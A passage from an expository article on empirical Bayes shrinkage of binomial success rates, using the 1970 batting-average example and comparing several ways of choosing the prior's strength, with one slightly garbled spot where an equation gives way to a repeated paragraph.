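| Kessinger | 13 | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| L. Alvarado | 12 | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.210 |
| Santo | 11 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.269 |
| Swoboda | 11 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.230 |
| Unser | 10 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.264 |
| Williams | 10 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Scott | 10 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.303 |
| Petrocelli | 10 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.264 |
| E. Rodriguez | 10 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
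| Campaneris | 9 | 0.200 | 0.252 | 0.286 |
| Munson | 8 | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 7 | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

The article gives a total squared error of 0.077 for the raw rates and 0.022 for the shrunken ones, a ratio of about 3.5. Kurz gets nearly the same totals, 0.0755 and 0.0214, from the rounded averages in the table. The raw and shrunken totals both include some luck from the rest of the season, which no forecast could have anticipated. Efron and Morris point out that removing this luck would make shrinkage look even better, because it adds the same expected amount to both totals.

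Clemente was the hard case, as they had intended. After a 0.400 start, he batted 0.346 for the rest of the season. His raw rate was 0.054 too high and his shrunken rate of 0.294 was 0.052 too low, so shrinkage barely helped. On the arcsine scale, his forecast is 0.290 and shrinkage makes it slightly worse, which is why that version improves the forecasts for 15 players instead of 16. Anyone who followed baseball knew from earlier seasons that he was much better than 0.294, but the formula treats him as one of 18 interchangeable players. Limiting how far the method can move an extreme rate would have improved his forecast but worsened the one for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then batted 0.316.

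The test is less impressive as evidence for using individual records. Forecasting the grand mean of 0.265 for all 18 players gives a total squared error of 0.024, so ignoring individual records achieves about 95% of the formula's improvement over the raw rates. The formula's amount of shrinkage was almost exactly right, though. With hindsight, the best multiplier for these players was about 0.19, and the formula gave 0.212 using only the first 45 at-bats.

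Eighteen players in one season are weak evidence, and Brown later ran a far larger test on the 2005 season. The 1975 paper has a second example, in which individual records matter more. It uses 17 versions of a standard statistical test, each for a different sample size. The test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, but the exact rate varies with the sample size. Efron and Morris simulated each version 500 times, counted the false alarms and shrank the 17 raw rates toward 0.05. They could calculate the true rates exactly, so luck in later results played no part. Forecasting 0.05 every time gave a larger total squared error than the raw rates (23.4 against 18.9, in units of the sampling variance), but the shrunken rates reduced it to 10.2.

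Their third example allowed unequal sample sizes. It used blood tests for the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure had 29% more cases than expected given its residents' ages, but the standard error was 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points. Shrinkage reduced these figures to 3.5% and 19%, reversing their order. This can't happen with equal sample sizes, because every estimate then moves the same fraction of the way toward the average. The cities' true rates were unknown, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

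### Why the theorem fails for success rates

Raw success rates are admissible, so Stein's result for normal measurements does not carry over to them. Nguyen and colleagues note that Johnson proved this in 1971 for several binomial rates: no method is at least as good as the raw rates at every set of true rates and better at some. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, extended this to every problem with a finite number of possible records. Success rates meet that condition because a player with 45 at-bats can have only 46 different hit totals, whereas a normal measurement can take any value.

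The obstacle is that the raw rate has no error when the true rate is exactly 0 or 1. A unit with a true rate of 0 fails on every trial, so its raw rate is always 0, which is exactly right. If another method is never worse than the raw rate for a single unit, it must also be exactly right in this case, so it must forecast 0 for any unit with no successes. For the same reason, it must forecast 1 for any unit with no failures. Normal measurements, by contrast, have an expected squared error of σ² at every true value, which leaves room for improvement everywhere.

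That leaves the records with at least one success and one failure. We can average each method's expected squared error over all true rates, giving each rate p a weight of 1/[p(1 − p)]. For a record with y successes in n trials, the forecast with the lowest weighted error is the mean of a Beta distribution with α = y and β = n − y, which is y/n. A method that differs from the raw rate on any of these records therefore has a higher weighted average error, and must be worse at some true rate. So no other method does at least as well as the raw rate at every true rate. With several units, the argument starts with every true rate at 0 or 1, then lets the rates take values in between, one unit at a time.

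Shrunken rates with a fixed Beta prior are also admissible, so neither method beats the other everywhere. Johnson found the general form of admissible methods for a single unit, which Skibinsky and Rukhin give in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*. Every admissible method is a posterior mean under some prior, except that it may forecast exactly 0 for the lowest counts and exactly 1 for the highest. The raw rate is the case where K is zero.

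A small example with ten units of 10 trials each shows the failure. Nine units have a true rate of exactly 0, and the tenth has a true rate of 0.20. The raw rates are always exactly right for the nine, so the expected total squared error of 0.016 comes entirely from the tenth. Lindley's version of the formula, with the sampling variance estimated as for the batters, raises the total to about 0.018. Whenever the tenth unit has any successes, the formula lowers its forecast by almost 0.07 and raises each of the others slightly above 0.

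But the right amount of shrinkage would have helped even here. The ten true rates have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0036, so K is 0.016/0.0036, or about 4.4. A forecaster who knew the mean and variance would have an expected total squared error of 0.011. The formula does worse than the raw rates because it has to estimate both from ten records, nine of which never vary.

For success rates, then, the only guarantee is the earlier one about the average over a population. With the correct m and K, shrunken rates have a lower average squared error than raw rates unless every true rate is 0 or 1. Unlike Stein's theorem, this guarantee may not hold for a particular set of units. It also requires good estimates of m and K, which are easier to get from many units than from a few. When rates are not close to 0 or 1, the difference between binomial and normal data matters little in practice.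 *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* acknowledges that batting averages violate the theorem's conditions but describes the effect as "quite insensitive to the exact probabilistic model".

### What happens with a single unit

Nguyen and colleagues ask whether empirical Bayes works for a single binomial unit. Choosing the prior by marginal likelihood, the probability of the record averaged over the prior for the true rate, gives no finite Beta prior and only returns the raw rate. Matching the mean and variance of the count also fails, because the equations give α = −y, but a Beta distribution needs a positive α.

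They then fix the prior mean at 0.50, which leaves only K to estimate from the unit's record. The results are erratic. With 4, 5 or 6 successes in 10 trials, the most likely K is infinite and the forecast is exactly 0.50. With 2 successes, K is about 3.3 and the forecast is 0.274. With no successes, K is zero and the forecast is the raw rate of 0.

Nguyen and colleagues judge this rule by its worst case, the highest expected squared error at any true rate. With 5 trials, the worst case is 0.0469, slightly lower than the raw rate's 0.0500. With 10 trials, it is 0.0277, higher than the raw rate's 0.0250. The rule's worst case is also higher than the raw rate's with 4 trials and at every other size they tried from 6 to 64. The rule does better than the raw rate only when the true rate is near 0.50.

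These results don't count against shrinkage with many units. K measures how much true rates differ between units, and a single unit contains no information about that. A raw rate of 0.60 could come from a population where every true rate is close to 0.60 or from one where they range from 0 to 1. Efron and Morris could estimate K for the batters because they had 18 averages and could compare their scatter with what luck alone would produce. They could also see that the batters' overall average was 0.265, whereas the single-unit rule assumes a centre of 0.50 without evidence. A rule that does badly at its worst true rate can also have a low average error over a population.

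A forecaster who does want the best possible worst case for one unit doesn't need to estimate anything. The *minimax* rule, which has the lowest worst-case squared error of any method, is

(y + √n/2)/(n + √n).

This is a shrunken rate with a prior mean of 0.50 and K equal to √n. Its expected squared error is 1/[4(√n + 1)²] at every true rate. With 10 trials, that is 0.0144, compared with a maximum of 0.0250 for the raw rate. But the raw rate is the better forecast for any unit with a true rate below about 0.17 or above about 0.83.

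The minimax rule would have been a poor choice for the batters. With 45 at-bats, K is only 6.7, and the rule pulls every average toward 0.50. Clemente's forecast rises from 0.400 to 0.413, and the total squared error for the 18 players is slightly higher than with their raw averages.

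## How can the prior's strength be estimated from the spread of the rates?

The prior mean m is easy to estimate because it is close to the overall success rate. K is harder to estimate because it depends on V, the spread of the true rates. Every method of estimating K therefore requires working out how much of the scatter in the raw rates is due to chance.

### Subtracting the luck

The simplest way is the *method of moments*, which chooses the prior whose mean and variance match estimates from the data. When all N units have n trials each, it has four steps:

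1. Average the raw rates to get m.
2. Add up the squared distances of the raw rates from m and divide by N − 1. This is the variance of the raw rates.
3. For each unit, calculate raw rate × (1 − raw rate)/(n − 1), and average the results. This is the part of the variance that luck accounts for.
4. Subtract the luck from the variance to get V, then set K = [m(1 − m) − V]/V.

The divisor in the third step is n − 1 because raw rate × (1 − raw rate) averages only (n − 1)/n of p(1 − p). The last step calculates the ratio of luck to spread described earlier.

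For the 18 batters of 1970, m is 0.2654 and the squared distances from m add up to 0.0824, so the variance is 0.0824/17 = 0.00485. Luck accounts for an estimated 0.00433 of that, which leaves 0.00052 for V. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.023 in true batting averages. K is then 0.1945/0.00052, or about 372 at-bats.

The James–Stein formula implied a K of about 167 for the same players. Almost all of the difference comes from one number. If we write the moment method as a multiplier on each player's distance from the average, it is

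1 − 17 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.108,

while the James–Stein multiplier has 15 in place of 17 and comes to about 0.212.

Dividing by 17 and dividing by 15 can both be justified. Dividing by 17 gives an unbiased estimate of the total variance, and so of V. But the forecasts depend on the weight K/(n + K), and an unbiased estimate of V doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the weight. Morris and Tang (2011) explain in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* that the weight is a convex function of V, so underestimating V raises the weight by more than overestimating V by the same amount lowers it. Errors in V therefore make the weight on the grand mean too large on average. With normal errors and 18 units, it is too large by a factor of 17/15, or 13%, and dividing by 15 removes the excess. With 500 units the divisors would be 499 and 497, and the difference would be negligible.

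A change from 17 to 15 can more than double the multiplier only because V is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Under the normal model, the standard error of the estimated V, as a fraction of V itself, is approximately

√(2/(N − 1)) × (1 + K/n).

For the batters, the standard error is 3.2 times the estimate. If the true K is 372, it would take about 690 players with 45 at-bats each to reduce the standard error to half of V. Longer records also help, but once n is well above K, only adding more units can reduce the error much further.

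### Weights when records differ in length

Few data sets have the same number of trials for every unit. The moment method still works if the variance expected from chance is calculated separately for each unit, using its own n, but the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each unit.

The most precise estimate of the prior mean weights each raw rate by the inverse of its total variance, which is V plus the variance due to luck. These weights are proportional to n/(n + K), the weight the raw rate gets in the unit's own forecast. This weighting lies between two common shortcuts. A plain average of the raw rates counts a unit with 2 trials as much as one with 2,000, while dividing total successes by total trials counts the larger unit a thousand times as much. If better units get more trials, as good batters do, the second shortcut also gives a higher mean than the first, and collecting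 more data won't remove the difference.

To estimate the spread, Morris and Tang start with an unbiased estimate of V from each unit, which is the squared distance of its rate from m minus the variance due to luck. The variance of that estimate is about 2(V + luck variance)², so the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the total variance. In a population with m = 0.30 and K = 40, one unit with 1,000 trials provides about as much information about V as 23 units with 10 trials each, whereas weighting by trials would count it as 100 such units.

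Both sets of weights depend on V, which is itself being estimated. The usual solution is to guess V, calculate the weights, re-estimate m and V, and repeat until the estimates settle. Brown does this for batting averages on an arcsine scale similar to Efron and Morris's. His moment version uses weights for the mean but counts all players equally for the spread. He reports that a single round is usually almost as accurate as continuing until the estimates settle.

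### Marginal likelihood

The second approach leaves the choice of weights to the probability model. Multiplying the beta-binomial probabilities of all the units' counts gives the marginal likelihood of m and K:

L(m, K) = ∏ [n!/(y! (n − y)!)] × B(y + Km, n − y + K(1 − m))/B(Km, K(1 − m)).

The forecaster picks the m and K that maximise L. No formula gives these values, so a computer searches for them, usually by maximising the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum. Searching over log K and the log odds of m is convenient because both can take any real value, and the moment estimates are a convenient starting point.

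Maximum likelihood is the natural choice when there are many units. It uses the exact binomial probabilities, so it gives longer records more weight and doesn't need the raw rates to be roughly normal, but it relies more heavily on the model being right. In Brown's test on a full season, the likelihood version, fitted on the arcsine scale, did worst of the shrinkage methods. Brown links this result to an independence assumption behind the method.

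For the 18 batters, the likelihood peaks at a K of about 790, more than twice the moment estimate, but the peak is almost flat. The batters' records are only 1.4% more probable with K = 790 than with an infinite K, which would mean that all 18 had the same true average. With K = 167, they are about 13% less probable than at the peak. The estimate of 790 is therefore of little use without the rest of the curve.

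To check whether the likelihood is higher at an infinite K than at a very large finite one, one can compare the sum of (y − nm)² over all units with m(1 − m) times the total number of trials, where m is total successes divided by total trials. If the first number is smaller, the counts vary less than expected from luck alone, and the likelihood rises as K goes to infinity. For the batters, the first number is slightly larger (166.9 against 157.9), so the likelihood is higher at a very large finite K.

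### When the estimated spread is zero

The moment method fails in the same way when the raw rates vary less than the estimated variation from luck, which makes V negative. The usual remedy, which Brown also adopts, is to replace a negative V with zero. K is then infinite, and every unit's forecast is the grand mean.

The estimated V is often zero or negative when there are few units, even if their true rates differ. Suppose the true K for batters is 167 and a forecaster draws a new sample of 18 players with 45 at-bats each. The chance that the estimated V is zero or below is about 29% by the normal approximation, compared with about 1% for 200 players. Morris and Tang show that when the prior mean is known, a negative estimate is more likely than a positive one whenever V is less than 2/(3N) times the sampling variance.

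The grand mean can still be a reasonable forecast in this situation, as it was for the batters. The ranges are a bigger problem, because a weight of 1 on the prior mean makes the usual posterior variance zero, as if the forecaster knew every unit's true rate exactly. Even when the estimated V is positive, Morris and Tang find that likelihood-based 95% ranges can contain the true value only 50% to 80% of the time.

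Their remedy is to multiply the likelihood by V before maximising it. The product is zero when V is zero, so the maximum can't be there. In one of their examples, ten measurements each have a sampling variance of 1 and a known mean, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 8. Luck alone would produce 10 on average, so the ordinary likelihood estimate of V is zero and the weight on the mean is 1. The adjusted likelihood gives a weight of 0.61. The two methods converge as the number of units grows.

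### Averaging over m and K

An analyst who can't determine K might reasonably use *full hierarchical Bayes* instead of picking one value. This method puts a prior on m and K, multiplies it by the marginal likelihood to get their joint posterior, and averages the shrunken rate over that posterior. Values of K that fit the data badly get little weight. The ranges for individual units then allow for the uncertainty about m and K without a separate correction.

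A standard prior on K has density proportional to 1/K², which makes all values of 1/K equally likely beforehand. In their paper on the statistical software package *Rgbp*, Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) combine it with a flat prior on the log odds of m. Since 1/K is V divided by the average of p(1 − p), this prior on K is close to a flat prior on V. Morris and Tang prefer a flat prior on V because, with normal data, the James–Stein weight is exactly what a Bayesian would calculate from one if V could be as low as minus the sampling variance. V can't be negative, and removing the negative values leaves a flat prior from zero upwards. In their example with ten measurements, averaging over this prior gives a weight of 0.66, close to the 0.61 from the adjusted likelihood.

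A flat prior on 1/K has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution. This does no harm if the posterior is *proper*, meaning that its total is finite. Tak and Morris (2015), in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, prove that with this prior the posterior is proper if and only if at least two units have had both a success and a failure. In their example of two bent coins, each tossed twice, only one of the nine possible pairs of head counts gives a proper posterior, namely one head on each coin. The condition is easy to meet with batters but can fail with rare events, for example when only one of five small hospitals has had any deaths.

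Tak and Morris also find that several published analyses used priors without checking that the posterior was proper. Two of the papers they discuss used a density proportional to 1/K, a natural-looking way to express ignorance. This prior gives an improper posterior for any data, because the likelihood levels off at a positive value as K grows, so the area under the posterior curve beyond any point is infinite. For a third prior, proportional to 1/K^1.5, a textbook by Gelman and colleagues correctly accepts a single unit with both successes and failures as enough for a proper posterior. Tak and Morris dispute this with a counterexample of one unit with 1 success in 2 trials, but the integral over K that they call infinite equals π.

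A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing proper priors on both K and m, which ensure that the posterior is proper. One such prior on K is 1/(1 + K)², which makes all values of K/(1 + K), the weight on the prior mean for a unit with one trial, equally likely.

Even a proper prior can strongly affect the estimate of K. The Stan case study analyses the 18 batters with a uniform prior on m and a prior on K proportional to 1/K^2.5 for values above 1. The posterior for K has a median of 64 and an 80% interval from about 25 to 211, which the case study describes as "not well determined". The case study presents its prior as the textbook's, but Tak and Morris show that the textbook's prior becomes 1/K^1.5 when written in terms of m and K. For the same 18 batters, a rough calculation with a normal approximation to the likelihood gives a median of about 59 under the case study's prior, close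 to the published 64, and about 210 under 1/K^1.5.

Tak and colleagues use the flat prior on 1/K for these players and shrink outfielders and other players toward separate means. They estimate K at 113, with a standard deviation of 0.957 on the log scale, so one standard deviation either way runs from 43 to 294. To test their ranges, they simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted model. The nominal 95% ranges contained the true averages about 97% of the time.

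### How much does the choice of K matter?

Estimates of K for the 18 batters, ignoring position, range from 64 to 790. The table shows how each would have affected the forecasts. The adjusted likelihood uses Morris and Tang's formula for equal variances, and the last row uses the median K from the Stan case study. The total squared error compares the forecasts with the players' averages for the rest of the season.

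| Method | K | Weight on raw rate | Clemente's forecast | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 790 | 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.0229 |
| Method of moments | 372 | 0.11 | 0.280 | 0.0219 |
| James–Stein | 167 | 0.21 | 0.294 | 0.0214 |
| Adjusted likelihood | 73 | 0.38 | 0.317 | 0.0244 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 64 | 0.41 | 0.321 | 0.0254 |

K varies by a factor of twelve across the five methods, but the total error varies by less than a fifth, and all five totals are far below the 0.0755 for the raw rates. The error curve is flat near the best weight, so moderate mistakes about K add little error. With only 18 players, K is hard to estimate and the ranking of the five methods is unreliable. The forecast for an extreme player is more sensitive to K. Clemente's varies by almost 0.05, which would matter to a team deciding what to pay him.

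### Short records and dropped units

A unit with one trial provides no information about K, because its chance of success is m whether the true rates all equal m or are scattered from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues show this for a prior centred on 0.50, where either result has probability one half for every K. The moment method fails in this case because it divides by n − 1, which is zero. Data from a million website visitors who each saw one advertisement once would give an excellent estimate of the average click rate but no information about how much visitors differ.

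Two trials per unit are enough in principle to estimate K. The probability that a unit has one success and one failure is 2m(1 − m) × K/(K + 1). With m = 0.30, this is 42% if all units have the same true rate, 41% if K is 40, and 35% if K is 5. Distinguishing 42% from 41% takes many thousands of units, but several hundred are enough to detect a K as low as 5.

Short records carry little information about the spread, but dropping them before fitting is safe only if the number of trials is unrelated to the true rates. In baseball the two are related, because managers give more at-bats to better hitters. The Variance Explained tutorial fits its main prior, with a mean of 0.259 and a K of about 304, only to players with at least 500 career at-bats. This leaves out the players with the shortest records, whose forecasts depend most on the prior. An appendix fits a beta-binomial to all 9,256 careers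 and gets α = 75 and β = 222, so the mean is 0.253 and K is 297.

The tutorial presents the close match between the two priors as reassuring, but their agreement on K may be partly coincidence. The first fit treats each raw average as a true average, without subtracting the variance due to luck. For a player with exactly 500 at-bats, that variance is about 0.0004, against a fitted V of about 0.0006. Leaving it in makes the estimated spread too large and K too small, while dropping the weaker hitters has the opposite effect.

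Brown also sets a minimum, of 11 at-bats, but because his arcsine transformation is nearly unbiased only with about 10 or more trials. The beta-binomial likelihood needs no such minimum, so a forecaster who uses it can keep every record, including units with one trial, which still help to estimate m.

### Choosing a method

The formula for the standard error of V gives a rough estimate of how many units are needed. If each record has about K trials, about 130 units reduce the standard error to a quarter of V. If the records are a tenth as long, reaching the same precision takes about 3,900 units.

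Above those numbers, the method of moments is adequate when records have similar lengths, and a forecaster can do it in a spreadsheet. When lengths differ widely, marginal likelihood makes better use of the data, as long as the number of trials isn't related to the true rates. Calculating both is useful because, with many units, a large difference between the two estimates suggests that the true rates don't follow a single Beta distribution or that they depend on the number of trials.

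With a few dozen units or fewer, or with an estimated V at or near zero, hierarchical Bayes is the safer choice, and the adjusted likelihood is a quick substitute. The forecaster should then try a second prior on K to see how far the forecasts move. Outside evidence may help more than either method. The 9,256 careers give a K of 297. Using that K with the 18 batters' own mean puts a weight of 0.13 on their raw averages and gives a total squared error of 0.0216, almost as low as the James–Stein total. Career averages may not have the same spread as averages within one season, but thousands of careers are probably a better guide to K than 18 players in April.

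## How can the prior's strength be tuned directly on forecast error?

The methods in the previous section choose the K that best fits the counts. A forecaster can instead choose the K whose forecasts have the lowest estimated error. This doesn't require the true rates to follow a Beta distribution, because the forecaster uses the formula for the shrunken rate only to generate candidate forecasts.

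The true rates are unknown, so the forecaster has to estimate the error too, either by comparing the forecasts with results that weren't used to make them or by applying a formula that corrects for using the same results twice. If the forecasts were simply compared with the raw rates they came from, K = 0 would always get a perfect score, because it leaves those rates unchanged.

### Tuning on a later period

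When the trials have dates, the forecaster can rehearse the real task on past data:

1. Divide the past record into an earlier and a later part.
2. Compute m from the earlier part, then every unit's shrunken rate for each K on a grid, such as 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, with zero and infinity at the ends.
3. For each K, average the squared differences between the shrunken rates and the raw rates in the later part.
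4. Take the K with the lowest average and use it with the newest records to forecast the next period.

Luck in the later raw rates adds the same expected amount to every K's score, so it makes the scores noisier but doesn't bias the choice of K.

For the 18 batters of 1970, the first 45 at-bats can serve as the earlier part and the rest of the season as the later part. A K of about 190 gives the lowest total squared error, and a forecaster could have used that value in 1971. But every K from about 100 to 550 gives a total within 5% of the minimum, so the data provide little reason to prefer one value in that range over another.

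With a time split, the measured forecast error also reflects any change in the true rates between periods, which the other two methods in this section can't detect. But a time split requires dated records, and many data sets contain only totals.

### Splitting each unit's trials at random

Each unit has to contribute data to both the training set and the test set. If whole units were set aside for testing, as is common in machine learning, the forecaster would have no record from which to forecast them. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, show how to split a unit's data using only its total.

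For a success count, data thinning is like drawing balls from an urn. A unit with 8 successes in 20 trials becomes an urn with 8 red balls and 12 white ones. The forecaster draws 5 balls without replacement as the testing part and leaves the other 15 as the fitting part. The number of red balls drawn, x, has a *hypergeometric distribution*:

P(x) = C(8, x) × C(12, 5 − x)/C(20, 5),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

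| Successes in testing part | Probability | Testing rate | Fitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.00 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 25.5% | 0.20 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 23.8% | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 0.80 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The testing and fitting parts are independent, even though a higher testing rate always comes with a lower fitting rate in the table. That pattern appears because the table fixes the total at 8, and it disappears once the total can vary. Under the binomial model, any 8 of the 20 trials are equally likely to have been the successes, so drawing from the urn is equivalent to picking 5 of the real trials at random. The results of those 5 don't affect the other 15, and both parts are binomial with the unit's own true rate.

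A forecaster who has the individual trials can simply pick 5 of them. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one procedure.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that each part's share of the information about p equals its share of the trials. A larger testing part gives less noisy scores but leaves fewer trials to forecast from. The forecaster can also split the 20 trials into five parts of 4, test on each part once while fitting on the other 16 trials, and average the five scores to reduce the noise. The method needs a known number of trials, and each part must contain whole trials, so it can't split a unit that has only one trial.

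Even so, the scores are noisy. In the running example, with m = 0.30, K = 40 and 20 trials per unit, a single split of each unit's trials into 15 and 5 requires about 500 units before the best K is expected to beat the grand mean by two standard errors.

### Why K carries over to the full records

The fitting parts are shorter than the full records, so a setting tuned on them must also work for longer records. K does, because it equals E[p(1 − p)]/V, and neither quantity depends on the number of trials, n. The weight on the raw rate, n/(n + K), would not carry over because it changes with n.

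Suppose the forecaster in the running example holds out half of each unit's 20 trials. The best weight for the remaining 10 trials is 10/50, or 0.20, but for the full record it is 20/60, or 0.33. Using the tuned weight of 0.20 on the full records would raise the average squared error by 8%, while using the tuned K of 40 would not raise it at all.

This argument assumes that the number of trials is unrelated to the true rates. If they are related, the best single K is a compromise between units with few trials and units with many, and thinning can change the best K.

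### Estimating the error with a formula

An unbiased risk estimate uses every trial for the forecasts and still gives an honest score for any K chosen in advance. Let w = n/(n + K) be the weight on the raw rate, and hold m fixed. For a unit with true rate p, the variance and squared bias of the shrunken rate add up to an expected squared error of

w² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × (p − m)².

Both terms contain p², and substituting the square of the raw rate would overstate it because of the luck in the raw rate.

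Counting pairs of trials avoids this. The chance that two different trials both succeed is p², and the fraction of a unit's pairs in which both did is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)). This fraction is therefore an unbiased estimate of p². In the same way, y(n − y)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). Substituting both, and y/n for p, gives the estimated error for one unit:

w² × y(n − y)/(n²(n − 1)) + (1 − w)² × [y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)) − 2my/n + m²].

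The forecaster adds this up over all units and finds the K that makes the sum smallest.

Each unit needs at least two trials, because a unit with one trial has no pairs. Its count is 0 or 1, so the expected value of anything computed from it is a linear function of p, which can't equal p² for every p.

For the unit with 8 successes in 20 trials and m = 0.30, the estimate of p² is 56/380 = 0.147 and the estimate of p(1 − p) is 96/380 = 0.253. The bracket, which estimates a squared distance, comes to −0.0026, even though a true squared distance can't be negative. The raw rate is 0.10 from m, which is less than chance alone would typically produce, so the best K for this unit by itself is infinite. A unit with 12 successes in 20 trials has a bracket of 0.077 and a best K of about 3.3. For the two units together, the best K is 0.505/0.0747, or about 6.8. Two units are too few to give a reliable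 K, but the errors average out over hundreds of units.

Averaging the thinned score over every possible split, with m fixed, would give exactly the risk estimate for records of the fitting part's length, plus a constant that doesn't depend on K. For squared error, the risk estimate therefore gives the same information as thinning, without the noise of a random split. Thinning and time splits are more flexible because they work with any way of scoring a forecast, such as one for a shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from unsold stock. Mukherjee, Brown and Rusmevichientong (2015), in *Efficient Empirical Bayes Prediction Under Check Loss Using Asymptotic Risk Estimates*, study such lopsided costs for normal data. They found an unbiased estimate difficult to construct and used an approximate one instead.

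### What the formula adds to the method of moments

Xie, Kou and Brown developed this approach in 2012 for normal data with unequal variances. Their 2016 paper, *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions*, extended it to binomial counts and several other kinds of data. Their formula for success rates is algebraically the same as the one above, and they minimise it over both K and m. With few units, they suggest fixing m at the plain average of the raw rates and correcting for each unit's influence on that average.

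When all records have the same length, this gives almost exactly the method-of-moments estimate. For the 18 batters, the corrected formula gives a K of about 372, the same as the moment estimate. Without the correction, K would be about 770.

Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, found the same kind of match for normal data with equal variances and a fixed target. Minimising the risk estimate gives the James–Stein formula with N in place of N − 2 and the weight capped at 1. This version has a lower expected total error than the raw measurements for every set of true values, but only when there are at least five measurements, whereas James–Stein needs three. It shrinks slightly too much, and the capped James–Stein estimate is always at least as good.

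The formula becomes useful when records differ in length. Setting the slope of the estimated error to zero gives

With the prior mean m fixed, the prior's strength K can be chosen to minimize the estimated total squared error of the shrunken rates (x + Km)/(n + K), where x is a group's number of successes in n trials and p is its true success rate. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = Σ u × [estimate of p(1 − p)] / Σ u × [estimate of (p − m)²], with u = n/(n + K)³ and the sums taken over groups. Because u depends on K, the equation must be solved numerically.

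K appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found numerically. The weight u is largest for units with n = K/2 and small for units with many trials, because K barely affects their forecasts. At K = 40, a unit with 10 trials gets 90 times the weight of a unit with 1,000. A likelihood or efficient moment estimate instead gives far more weight to the unit with 1,000 trials.

### One weight for every unit

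Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, treat the true rates as fixed numbers, as Stein did, without assuming any population that they came from. Their starting point is an identity for a binomial count, which holds for any function g:

(1 − p) × E[y g(y)] = p × E[(n − y) g(y + 1)].

It does for binomial counts what integration by parts did for normal errors in the James–Stein proof. The expected squared error of a forecast f is E[f²] − 2p × E[f] + p². The last term is the same for every method, and the data give E[f²] directly, so only p × E[f] is a problem. For the raw rate, choose g(y) = y − 1. The identity then rearranges to

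p × E[y/n] = E[y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1))],

which is the pair-counting estimate again. Chen and Lei show that an unbiased estimate of p × E[f] exists whenever f is a polynomial in y of degree less than n. A shrunken rate has degree one, which again means at least two trials.

Their estimator, leaving out an optional term for other information about the units, is

λ × y/n + (1 − λ) × (total successes/total trials),

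with the same weight λ for every unit. They choose λ by minimising the estimated error. The overall rate includes each unit's own successes, so the estimate is slightly biased. Chen and Lei bound the bias by the largest number of trials divided by N, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. The bound is very loose. With 1,000 units of 20 trials it is 0.02, several times the error of the forecasts themselves, but in the running example the actual bias is only about 0.00001.

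They also prove that the *regret*, the extra average squared error from using the estimated λ instead of the best one, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The estimated λ typically misses the best one by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and because the error curve is a parabola in λ, the regret is proportional to the square of that miss. The proof requires bounded record lengths and a best λ strictly between 0 and 1.

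With a common weight, the average of the forecasts, weighted by trials, equals the overall rate exactly. Chen and Lei call this *reporting consistency*. Suppose one unit has 6 successes in 10 trials and another has 24 in 90, for an overall rate of 0.30. With λ = 0.5, the forecasts are 0.45 and 0.283, which imply 4.5 and 25.5 successes, matching the observed total of 30. With K = 40 and m = 0.30, the forecasts are 0.36 and 0.277, and the implied total is 28.5. Chen and Lei, who apply their method to patents, job applications and school tests, argue that such a mismatch could cause trouble in court or with a regulator.

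This consistency can add a lot of error when records differ in length. Suppose half the units in the running example have 10 trials and half have 1,000. The best common weight is 0.33, and its average squared error is 0.0034, compared with 0.0021 for weights of n/(n + K). Most of the added error comes from the long records. Their raw rates are already very accurate forecasts, and moving them two-thirds of the way to the overall rate makes their error about 11 times as large.

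*Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman and Hunter, 2026) uses a common weight to shrink estimates of several treatments' effects and gives a condition that guarantees lower total squared error. For independent normal estimates shrunk toward a fixed point, the largest sampling variance must be less than a quarter of the sum of all the variances. One very short record among a few long ones can violate this condition.

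Xie and colleagues have a more flexible method that doesn't require choosing between the two kinds of weight in advance. It finds the best weights subject only to the rule that a longer record never gets more shrinkage than a shorter one. A common weight and n/(n + K) both satisfy this rule, so with enough units the method is at least as accurate as either. With few units, its extra flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise.

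For most forecasts, n/(n + K) is the better default. The common weight makes sense when the records have similar lengths or when the forecasts must add up to a published total.

### When the Beta model is wrong

Xie and colleagues compared the risk estimate with marginal likelihood and the method of moments in simulations averaging about five trials per unit. When the true rates came from a Beta distribution, all the methods approached the lowest error possible with weights of n/(n + K). Marginal likelihood and the method of moments got there with fewer units because they make better use of the data when the model is right.

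A prior with the wrong shape made little difference on its own. In another simulation, half the true rates came from a Beta distribution centred on 0.25 and half from one centred on 0.75, so the population had two humps. All the methods again approached the lowest possible error. As with the best linear forecast, only the mean and spread of the true rates mattered.

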